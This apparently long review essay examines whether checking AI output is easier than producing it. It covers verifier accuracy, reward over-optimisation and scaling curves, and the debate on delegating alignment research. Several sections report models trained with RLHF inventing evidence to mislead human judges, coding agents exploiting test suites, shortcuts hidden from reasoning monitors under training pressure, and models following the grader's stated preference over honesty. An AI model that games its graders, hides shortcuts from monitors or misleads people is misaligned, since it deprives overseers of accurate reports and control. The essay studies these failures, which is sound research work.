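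The strength of the generator mattered most for catching mistakes. On mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so harder problems alone don't explain the gap. Examples that Zhou and colleagues examined suggest that weak models' mistakes are easier to catch because these models often contradict themselves. A strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution looks like a good one.

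This difference has a large effect on filtering. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from both generators. It accepts 32% of the weak model's wrong answers, so filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.95/0.32, or about 3. It accepts 83% of the strong model's wrong answers, so filtering multiplies the odds by only 1.14. If half of each model's answers were correct to begin with, filtering would raise that share to about 75% for the weak model and 53% for the strong one.

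Checking answers can bring a weaker model's accuracy close to a stronger model's. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

Problem difficulty had a different effect. Verifiers accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, but their rate of rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong, which leads it to reject a correct answer that doesn't match. A verifier that works this way doesn't benefit from checking being easier than producing, because it has to produce an answer in order to check one.

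A verifier's skill at solving problems helped most at medium difficulty, where its accuracy rose steadily with that skill. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, when right and wrong answers counted equally. Replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o made little difference on these problems. These models are now old, and newer ones can solve many of the problems that were hard for them, but the pattern may still hold for problems that are hard for newer models. The results for strong generators also held in Zhou and colleagues' tests of models trained to reason at length.

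### Better writers are usually better judges

In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their chat answers to those of a fixed rival, and again by how well the models' own judgements matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult and mostly technical requests, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended requests. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

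These correlations were much lower when the researchers didn't filter out doubtful cases. They discarded the pairs on which GPT-4o's choice changed when the two answers were swapped, which were more than half of the total. GPT-4o was also the standard for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would do well in both. Human preferences provide some support, however. A combination of the judging test and a separate test of following instructions ranked 23 models in almost the same order as Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, with a correlation of 0.94.

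A high correlation doesn't show whether models check better than they produce. If every model became 20 points worse at judging, the correlation would stay the same. It is therefore compatible with the claim in West and colleagues' early paper *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which Liu and colleagues summarise as saying that language models can sometimes be better at producing than at evaluating. Song and colleagues found the reverse on mathematics, and both can be true of different tasks. The correlation can help someone choose a judge from several models, but it gives little indication of how far to trust the chosen model.

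### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are much harder to judge than mathematics answers, which can be checked against a key, or chat answers, which are quick to compare. The real test of a proposal is to do the research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety experiments an experienced researcher would prefer.

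Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement was 68% among revised scores in which a researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

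They estimate that other researchers would match the labels on 77% of these pairs, based on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposal with the person who set the label. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the labels was 83%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and the rest were indistinguishable from guessing.

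Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right, while guessing would get about nine. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to concentrate on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs.

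Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at carrying out tasks apparently doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form an opinion. The researchers had about 6 minutes to read and score each proposal and about 4 to discuss it, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The labels are also people's predictions, and nobody ran the experiments to see which were worthwhile, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could be right. The test measures only judging, so it can't show whether models are worse at judging proposals than at writing them.

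Models do far better at research when they can measure success. In work that Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, in small open models. The agents could see from a test score whether each idea had worked. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

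*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments when they can see the results. On eight machine-learning problems, the model decided what to try next, and a separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported back. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the best human attempts, reaching the same score with about 43% as much computation, though the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 87%. A poor choice does less harm here than in *TASTE*, because the model can see from the result that the choice was poor and try something else. In *TASTE*, models had to judge a proposal before anyone had tried it.

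Much professional work gives no such feedback. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Using a model with that preference to filter its own training data is risky, because it would discard the examples that could teach it the most.

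## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives the top score to one answer in 1,000 regardless of quality. Perhaps those answers contain a phrase that was common in good answers when the judge was trained. The judge is right on 99.9% of random pairs, so a test on ordinary answers would reveal few errors. But if a generator writes 1,000 answers to a question and the judge picks the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it picks one of these wrongly scored answers. With 5,000 answers, the chance is over 99%.

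Both tests use the same judge, but the second includes only the answers the judge scores highest, which is where its worst overestimates collect. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes highly scored answers more common, whether or not their scores are accurate. *Over-optimisation* occurs when training or selection optimises a judge's score so strongly that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this in their Reddit summaries.

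### Best-of-N with a noisy judge

The simplest case to calculate is a judge whose errors are ordinary noise. Let Q be an answer's true quality and S the judge's score, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is another standard normal variable, independent of S. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest S. That choice carries no information about Z, so Z still averages zero among the winners, and the expected quality of the winner is

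E[Q of the winner] = ρ × E[highest of N scores].

An imperfect judge yields exactly ρ times the gain of a perfect one, for which ρ is 1. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves this and confirms it by simulation.

The highest of 16 standard normal scores averages about 1.77. If a perfect judge picks the best of 16 answers, its pick will therefore average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in quality, which is better than about 96% of ordinary answers. If the judge has ρ = 0.5, its pick will average only 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 81%. The weaker judge still gives its pick an average score of 1.77, so a developer who took the scores at face value would expect twice the real improvement.

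More samples can make up for a noisy judge, but it takes many more. For large N, a judge with correlation ρ needs about N^(1/ρ²) answers to match a perfect judge with N. For N = 16 and ρ = 0.5, the exact calculation gives just under 3,000 answers. The approximation gives 65,536 because it is poor for numbers this small.

In this model, quality never declines. As long as ρ is positive, an answer with a higher score is better on average, so a larger N always helps a little. If experiments show quality falling, something other than ordinary noise must be responsible. One candidate is *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that enormous mistakes are rare but much more common than a normal distribution allows. The judge with the one-in-1,000 fault is an extreme example. The table gives the average gain in standard deviations for three judges, assuming that the faulty judge picks at random among the answers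 it wrongly gives the top score:

| Number of answers | Perfect judge | Noisy judge, ρ = 0.5 | Faulty on one answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 3.68 | 1.84 | 0.02 |

The faulty judge is almost perfect when choosing from 16 answers, but it becomes almost useless when there are 5,000. The noisy judge would do far worse in a test on ordinary pairs, yet it is the better judge to use when choosing from a very large number of answers.

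Quality can also fall because the highest-scoring answers are unlike anything in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Reinforcement learning can then train the policy to write answers so long that the rule no longer holds.

Whether a decline appears depends on the task. Reddy M and Karmakar had a simple learned judge pick short programs by counting the operations in them, and measured true quality by running the programs. In a language with six operations, the quality of the chosen programs peaked at around 512 samples and was much lower at 2,048. In a much larger set of programs, it only levelled off. The correlation also poorly predicted how well selection worked outside the normal model. When choosing from 4,096 programs, one judge with a correlation of about 0.5 reached only 32% of the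 quality a perfect judge achieved. Language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 reached 74% when choosing from 32. Selection depends on how a judge ranks the best-looking answers, and a correlation over all answers is a poor measure of that.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because people have to judge fresh answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

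The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The square root of the KL divergence is a natural unit. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about log N − 1 for large N, and the highest of N normal scores grows roughly as √(2 log N). With ordinary noise alone, the gain would therefore be nearly a straight line in d, but the β term bends it downwards.

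For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then checked that it predicted results up to N = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

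They attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike the proxy's training data, which fits the argument about the normal model, though they didn't test this directly. Larger proxies had smaller β for both methods, so their scores stayed reliable for longer under optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it.

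The 6-billion-parameter policy and the 1.2-billion one peaked at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the judge faster. It did have less to gain, because it started out better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

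In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty therefore had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still be a convenient way to stop in time if the developer knows where the gold score peaks.

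### Later work on the curves

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Judges are known to favor longer answers, but correcting the training objective for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

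Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model the qualities of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, a given question makes a fraction p of them relevant, and the developer has M comparisons. The gain of any policy with a KL divergence of at most K then satisfies

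gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

M comparisons include at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. They give no information about the quality of other answers, so a policy can't do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of n normal draws is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. Once the divergence K exceeds log(2pM), increasing it further brings no benefit, and with a real reward model it risks harm. The divergence a developer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

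Collecting more data therefore helps slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, log M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80.3%. The experiment shows that returns diminish sharply, but it doesn't clearly distinguish between the first two formulas. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training policies, and no people took part.

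### Fresh labels and ensembles

Another remedy is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did with their robots. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of the benefit. Suppose training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

βd log k,

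so ten rounds would add about 2.3βd. The formula can't hold for ever, since it implies that unlimited rounds bring unlimited gains, and Gao and colleagues offered it as a prediction and not a measurement.

Reddy M and Karmakar measured the effect in a small reinforcement learning experiment where running the model's output gave the true reward. With a frozen reward model, the proxy score rose while the true reward fell by 90%. When they refitted the reward model on true results for 10% of the outputs, the policy kept six times as much true reward. If both runs had reached the same level before the fall, the refitted run kept about 60% of it, so the fresh labels reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Spending the same budget on labels from a language model worked less well, presumably because those labels also contain a judge's errors. An alarm meant to warn when the reward model had drifted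 failed its first test.

In the same researchers' program-writing experiments, new labels on the answers that selection was currently favouring were as useful as about ten times as many labels on random answers, because random answers seldom include the mistakes that the policy is learning to exploit.

An *ensemble* combines several reward models so that an answer scores highly only if they agree, for instance by taking the lowest of their scores. If three reward models each independently overrate one answer in 1,000, all three will overrate only one in a billion. But reward models that start from the same language model, as Gleave and Irving's did, are likely to learn the same fault, and then the lowest score is no more reliable than any single score. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation. According to the title of one, ensembles "mitigate but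 do not eliminate" the exploitation.

### When people are the judges

In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold model is right by definition, but human labellers make mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to exploit those mistakes.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. It chose between two options and argued for its choice. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs. The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of this kind of answer and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed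 the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

Then 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, judged the answers to the questions, with 3 minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with 10 minutes each and the chance to run them. Correct judgements earned more money. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judgements a great deal:

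| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems were hard don't affect it. In the first row, people ended up wrong more than half the time. They were also more confident in their wrong verdicts.

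The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage, and built consistent arguments for the wrong option. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote but failed others. The programming reward came close to directly encouraging this, so the result for programs is less surprising than the result for questions, where the reward came from people's own judgements.

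The time limit probably made the effect larger. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could check an argument against the whole text in 3 minutes. The models are also small and old. But professional labelers work quickly too, and a stronger model can write an answer that takes an expert hours to check.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. The method had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers. Detectors that work on planted bad behaviour may therefore be of little use against bad behaviour that ordinary training produces.

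### Exploiting tests and model judges

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that coding agents exploited test suites, which seem a much safer judge than a hurried person. The tasks came from real repairs to public software, so the correct repair was often online. In one analysis, agents retrieved the published solution or something like it in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% overall. Training that rewards passing will make agents look up solutions more often.

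The team had already cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it and removed later changes from the software's history. It then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt, including commands, files opened and network access, and penalised suspicious patterns. Periodically during training, another model checked recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list of suspicious patterns.

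| Average over three tests of software repair | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the monitor had made the agent worse. The figures do depend on the monitor, since a shortcut it misses counts as an honest pass. The baseline also had no monitor, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from updating the list.

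Model judges have their own weaknesses. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, judges that looked at the source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models wrote longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, didn't have this problem and led to better pages. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its output with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge, a language model, and caused it to accept wrong answers. Adding a general style check to the judge stopped this.

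A fixed reward can stay effective as a policy becomes more capable if it captures the whole goal. The rules of Hex never changed while Anthony and colleagues' player improved, because winning by those rules is the whole goal. In software, a test suite covers only part of what the user wants, and a better policy has more ways to satisfy that part alone. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so the verifier has to improve too. That applies to software like this, but it is too strong as a general law.

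### Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes mention a shortcut there. Training can penalise them for mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives results from a run in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

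If the signs in the solutions are an accurate measure of shortcuts, the model took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The pressure on the reasoning therefore hid many shortcuts without making them rarer. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the wording hardly changed, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in words that mention shortcuts. The experiment was small and not part of any released model.

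The Qwen Team's monitor avoids some of this danger because it penalises actions. An agent can download a published solution without writing about it, but the download still appears in the record. But training against any monitor rewards shortcuts that the monitor can't detect, which is a reason to keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the result.

### Learning to please the grader in general

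Beyond particular tricks, a model could also learn the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells the two apart by changing what the model believes about its grader.

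One way to measure how much a model follows its grader is to fine-tune two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then face the same situation, and the difference in their behaviour measures how much they follow the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want.

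The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one coding task the model has promised to be honest and can finish only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
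| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader's preference almost entirely, and this was often explicit in its written reasoning. In 14 coding tests about harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, the preference for the grader's side also tended to grow during training, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit its rewards raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

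Correcting a judge's mistakes during training wouldn't necessarily remove this tendency. A model that predicts the corrected judge's ratings well earns as much reward as one with the intended goal, so training doesn't favor the second. The difference would appear later, in work that nobody grades or that the grader can't assess.

Each copy's rate is harder to interpret on its own. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break promises much less often than before, probably because both discuss honesty at length. The late version was already breaking most of its promises before anyone changed its beliefs, and the documents about a grader that rewards finishing left that rate nearly unchanged.

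## Is checking easier than producing in general?

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one varies widely between tasks. Some researchers still defend the general rule that checking is easier, because they want AI systems to do work that people would then only have to judge. They care most about *alignment research*, the search for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend. If the rule holds there, a few people could direct far more research than they could do themselves, but if it fails, they could approve mistaken research and build the next system on it.

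### The case for a general rule

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly bases training with reward models on the assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Easier can mean that evaluation takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that writes research papers. Writing a brilliant paper takes expertise and months of work, but peer reviewers routinely assess papers in much less time.

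Leike and colleagues allow an exception for yes-or-no questions, because someone who receives only the answer "yes" has to work out the answer to check it. They argue that the assumption that checking is easier than producing holds again once the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to judge than to write. That depends on the judge noticing when an explanation is bad. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the models argued for their answers, and people accepted 65% of the wrong ones after the models had been trained.

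In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, calls it a very general principle that checking is easier than producing. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Companies have to decide whom to promote, though they can't spend as long assessing employees' work as the employees spend doing it. Leike also notes that the principle fails in the market for nutritional supplements, where few buyers can test what is in them and many products don't contain what the label promises.

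His evidence about research comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. Committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time. With the same acceptance rate and 77% agreement, each would accept only 54% of the papers the other accepted. Reviewing gives some information about a paper's quality for about 1% of the labour of writing it, but the decisions are noisy, and two committees can also agree on a paper that is wrong.

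A related argument is that judgement carries over to unfamiliar situations better than skill does. Reward models are often made by adding only a small layer to a language model, and children know what they want long before they can get it. An unsure judge can also give a low score to be safe, while an unsure agent still has to choose an action. But the small size of the added layer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the layer uses the internal state of a whole language model, which does most of the computation. Reward models that did well on ordinary answers have also failed badly when policies were trained to maximise their scores.

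### A program that halts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a program that halts (eventually stops), such as a single line that prints "hello". But no program can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it halts.

To prove this, suppose someone had written such a checker. Someone else could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "never halts". The checker would be wrong about this program in both cases.

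The opponent in this proof designs a submission to defeat a particular checker, and Wentworth thinks submissions designed this way also make checking hard in practice. A producer can stick to methods it understands, but a judge has to assess whatever it receives, including work designed to deceive.

Wentworth also objects to using P ≠ NP to support the rule, as both Leike's essay and the earlier paper do. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P ≠ NP, some of those problems are hard to solve, but this doesn't show how many problems are easy to check. He suspects that everyday examples are biased in the same way, because people tend to buy and outsource the kinds of work whose quality they can see. Wei writes that anyone who has learned about the asymmetry will notice it everywhere, but one would also expect this if people seldom noticed hard-to-check work.

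Several readers thought the halting example was unfair because it compares making one program with judging every program. One pointed out that for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than answering, because the checker can always work out the answer itself. This is true, and it doesn't contradict Wentworth. A generator asked whether a given program halts would have the same difficulty as the checker, but a generator asked for any program that halts can choose an easy one. A policy in training often has this freedom to choose, and training favours whatever submissions get past the judge.

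### Sending work back and asking for evidence

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the early papers on human comparisons and on debate, replied to Wentworth that a judge doesn't have to decide every case. If the judge asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, it's easy to make one of 12 inches. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take precise instruments, but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a judge who asks for a program that halts can send back one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, without deciding whether it halts.

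Software developers already limit what they accept in this way. As another reader noted, many websites don't let users enter HTML, the code of web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler notation that can't express the dangerous parts. Similarly, a judge of programs could accept only those that have no loops or recursive calls and so are certain to halt. But it would also reject some good programs. Any checker that always gives an answer and never accepts a program that runs forever must reject some programs that halt.

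The judge can reject fewer answers if the producer has to supply evidence. Another reader offered *semiprimes*, numbers that are the product of two primes, as a better example than halting. Someone testing whether 8,633 is a semiprime by trying the primes in order won't find a divisor until the 24th prime, 89, which goes into it 97 times. If the producer supplies 89 and 97, the judge only has to multiply them and confirm that both are prime.

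With large numbers, whether anyone can check an answer depends on the evidence supplied with it. Suppose the task is to produce a 600-digit number that is the product of exactly two primes. About one in 690 numbers of around 300 digits is prime, and fast tests recognise primes, so a computer can find two and multiply them within seconds. Without the factors, a judge can quickly establish that the product isn't prime, but nobody has published a practical way to tell whether it has two prime factors or more. A cheat could therefore submit the product of three 200-digit primes undetected. If the judge requires two factors, at least one of the cheat's will fail a quick primality test. An honest producer can easily meet this requirement because it already knows the factors.

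Leike's essay applies the same rule to AI systems. Suppose a model writes code that relies on some number being prime but can't show that it is. Leike would throw the code out, whether the claim comes from a reliable hunch or an attempt to slip in a bug. This protects people but may discard good work, and the loss could be large. Leike discusses a model that predicts the effects of new drugs accurately but can't explain its predictions. Human trials could confirm that a drug works but might miss side effects that take many years to appear.

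Sending work back or asking for evidence doesn't help when a mistake looks clear and well supported. Wentworth replies to Christiano that an adversary searches for work that fools the judge, so the judge never thinks to do either. Ordinary training against a judge has the same effect, even if the model has no bad intentions.

### Finding a flaw and showing there are none

Christiano's other reply is that hidden flaws can be easier to confirm than to find. For example, it can be extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but someone who points out a real one can usually prove it quickly. Leike makes the same point about bugs in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A second AI system could therefore search for flaws, and people could confirm what it finds.

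Another participant in the thread objected that this helps only while the second system keeps finding flaws. When it stops, there may be no flaws left, or it may have missed some or be withholding them. *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes a similar remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that software tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

The two sides are talking about claims with different logical forms. A reviewer can show that code has a security hole by pointing to the hole, but no single example can show that the code has none, because that is a claim about every possible attack.

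| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This graph has a Hamiltonian cycle | The route | Nobody knows a short proof that works for every graph |
| This number is a semiprime | Its two prime factors | Its full list of prime factors |
| This program halts | A record of the run, which may be far too long to read | A proof that it runs for ever, which may not exist |
| This code has no security hole | A formal proof, if anyone can find one | A working attack |

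Wentworth's own example is an existence claim. A program halts if there is some step at which it stops, and running it to that step would prove that it halts. But no formula or program can calculate in advance how long that run might be. Having short evidence, as the definition of NP requires, is therefore as important as the form of the claim.

Leike and colleagues write the simple case as ∃x φ(x), which means there is a behaviour x that the user judges to be good. Work that has to be free of flaws has the longer form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which can be read as "there is an answer x that survives every objection y". For such tasks, they propose training another agent to help the user examine x.

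A proof can sometimes show that something has no flaws. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, would cover infinitely many zeros at once. To prove that ordinary software is secure, someone would also have to define "secure" exactly, and the proof would cover only that definition.

Whether a judge needs to catch every flaw depends on how much harm a missed one would do. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

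Suppose each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a deliberate flaw. If a model plants one flaw in each of 50 pieces of work, the checks have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. On average, though, nine flaws get through before the first catch. A company could accept that if it can repair the damage afterwards. The checks would be a poor safeguard where a single flaw could do irreversible harm, and a worse one if all the flaws exploited the same blind spot.

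### When nobody has written down what counts as good

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to whether checking is generally easier than producing. He expects that thorough research into almost any product in his house would reveal faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. He expects alignment research by AI systems to turn out badly for the same reason.

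When a reader asked whether such tasks lie outside NP, Wentworth said that most real problems do. For example, he can't write a formula that is true exactly when a refrigerator is the best one for him by his long-term values. If he hired someone to write part of an app in C, formally specifying what the code should do would take at least as much work as writing the code.

Another reader replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in complexity theory's sense. Counting how many settings of its variables make a logical formula true is thought to be very hard, but a computer could do it slowly by trying them all. Nobody can describe even a slow program that would find the best refrigerator for Wentworth, because the buyer has no exact standard for what counts as best. Theorems about running time therefore don't apply to the choice.

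A refrigerator is still far easier to judge than to build. Wentworth's example suggests that people may judge too poorly to get what they want, which can be true even if producing is harder still. He says that Christiano's view seems stronger than the slogan, and that the real disagreement is about whether checking is easy enough for delegation to work. Another reader reports the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly revealed good features the reader hadn't noticed. Wentworth agrees that researching many products thoroughly would test his claim, but says it would be expensive.

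### What would settle the disagreements

The halting theorem is proven, so no observation could change it. P ≠ NP is still open. It is also unknown whether the claim that something has no flaws always has a short proof when every possible flaw is short and quick to confirm. Most complexity theorists expect that some such claims have no short proof. But proofs about worst cases wouldn't show how well people can judge the code or research that AI systems actually produce.

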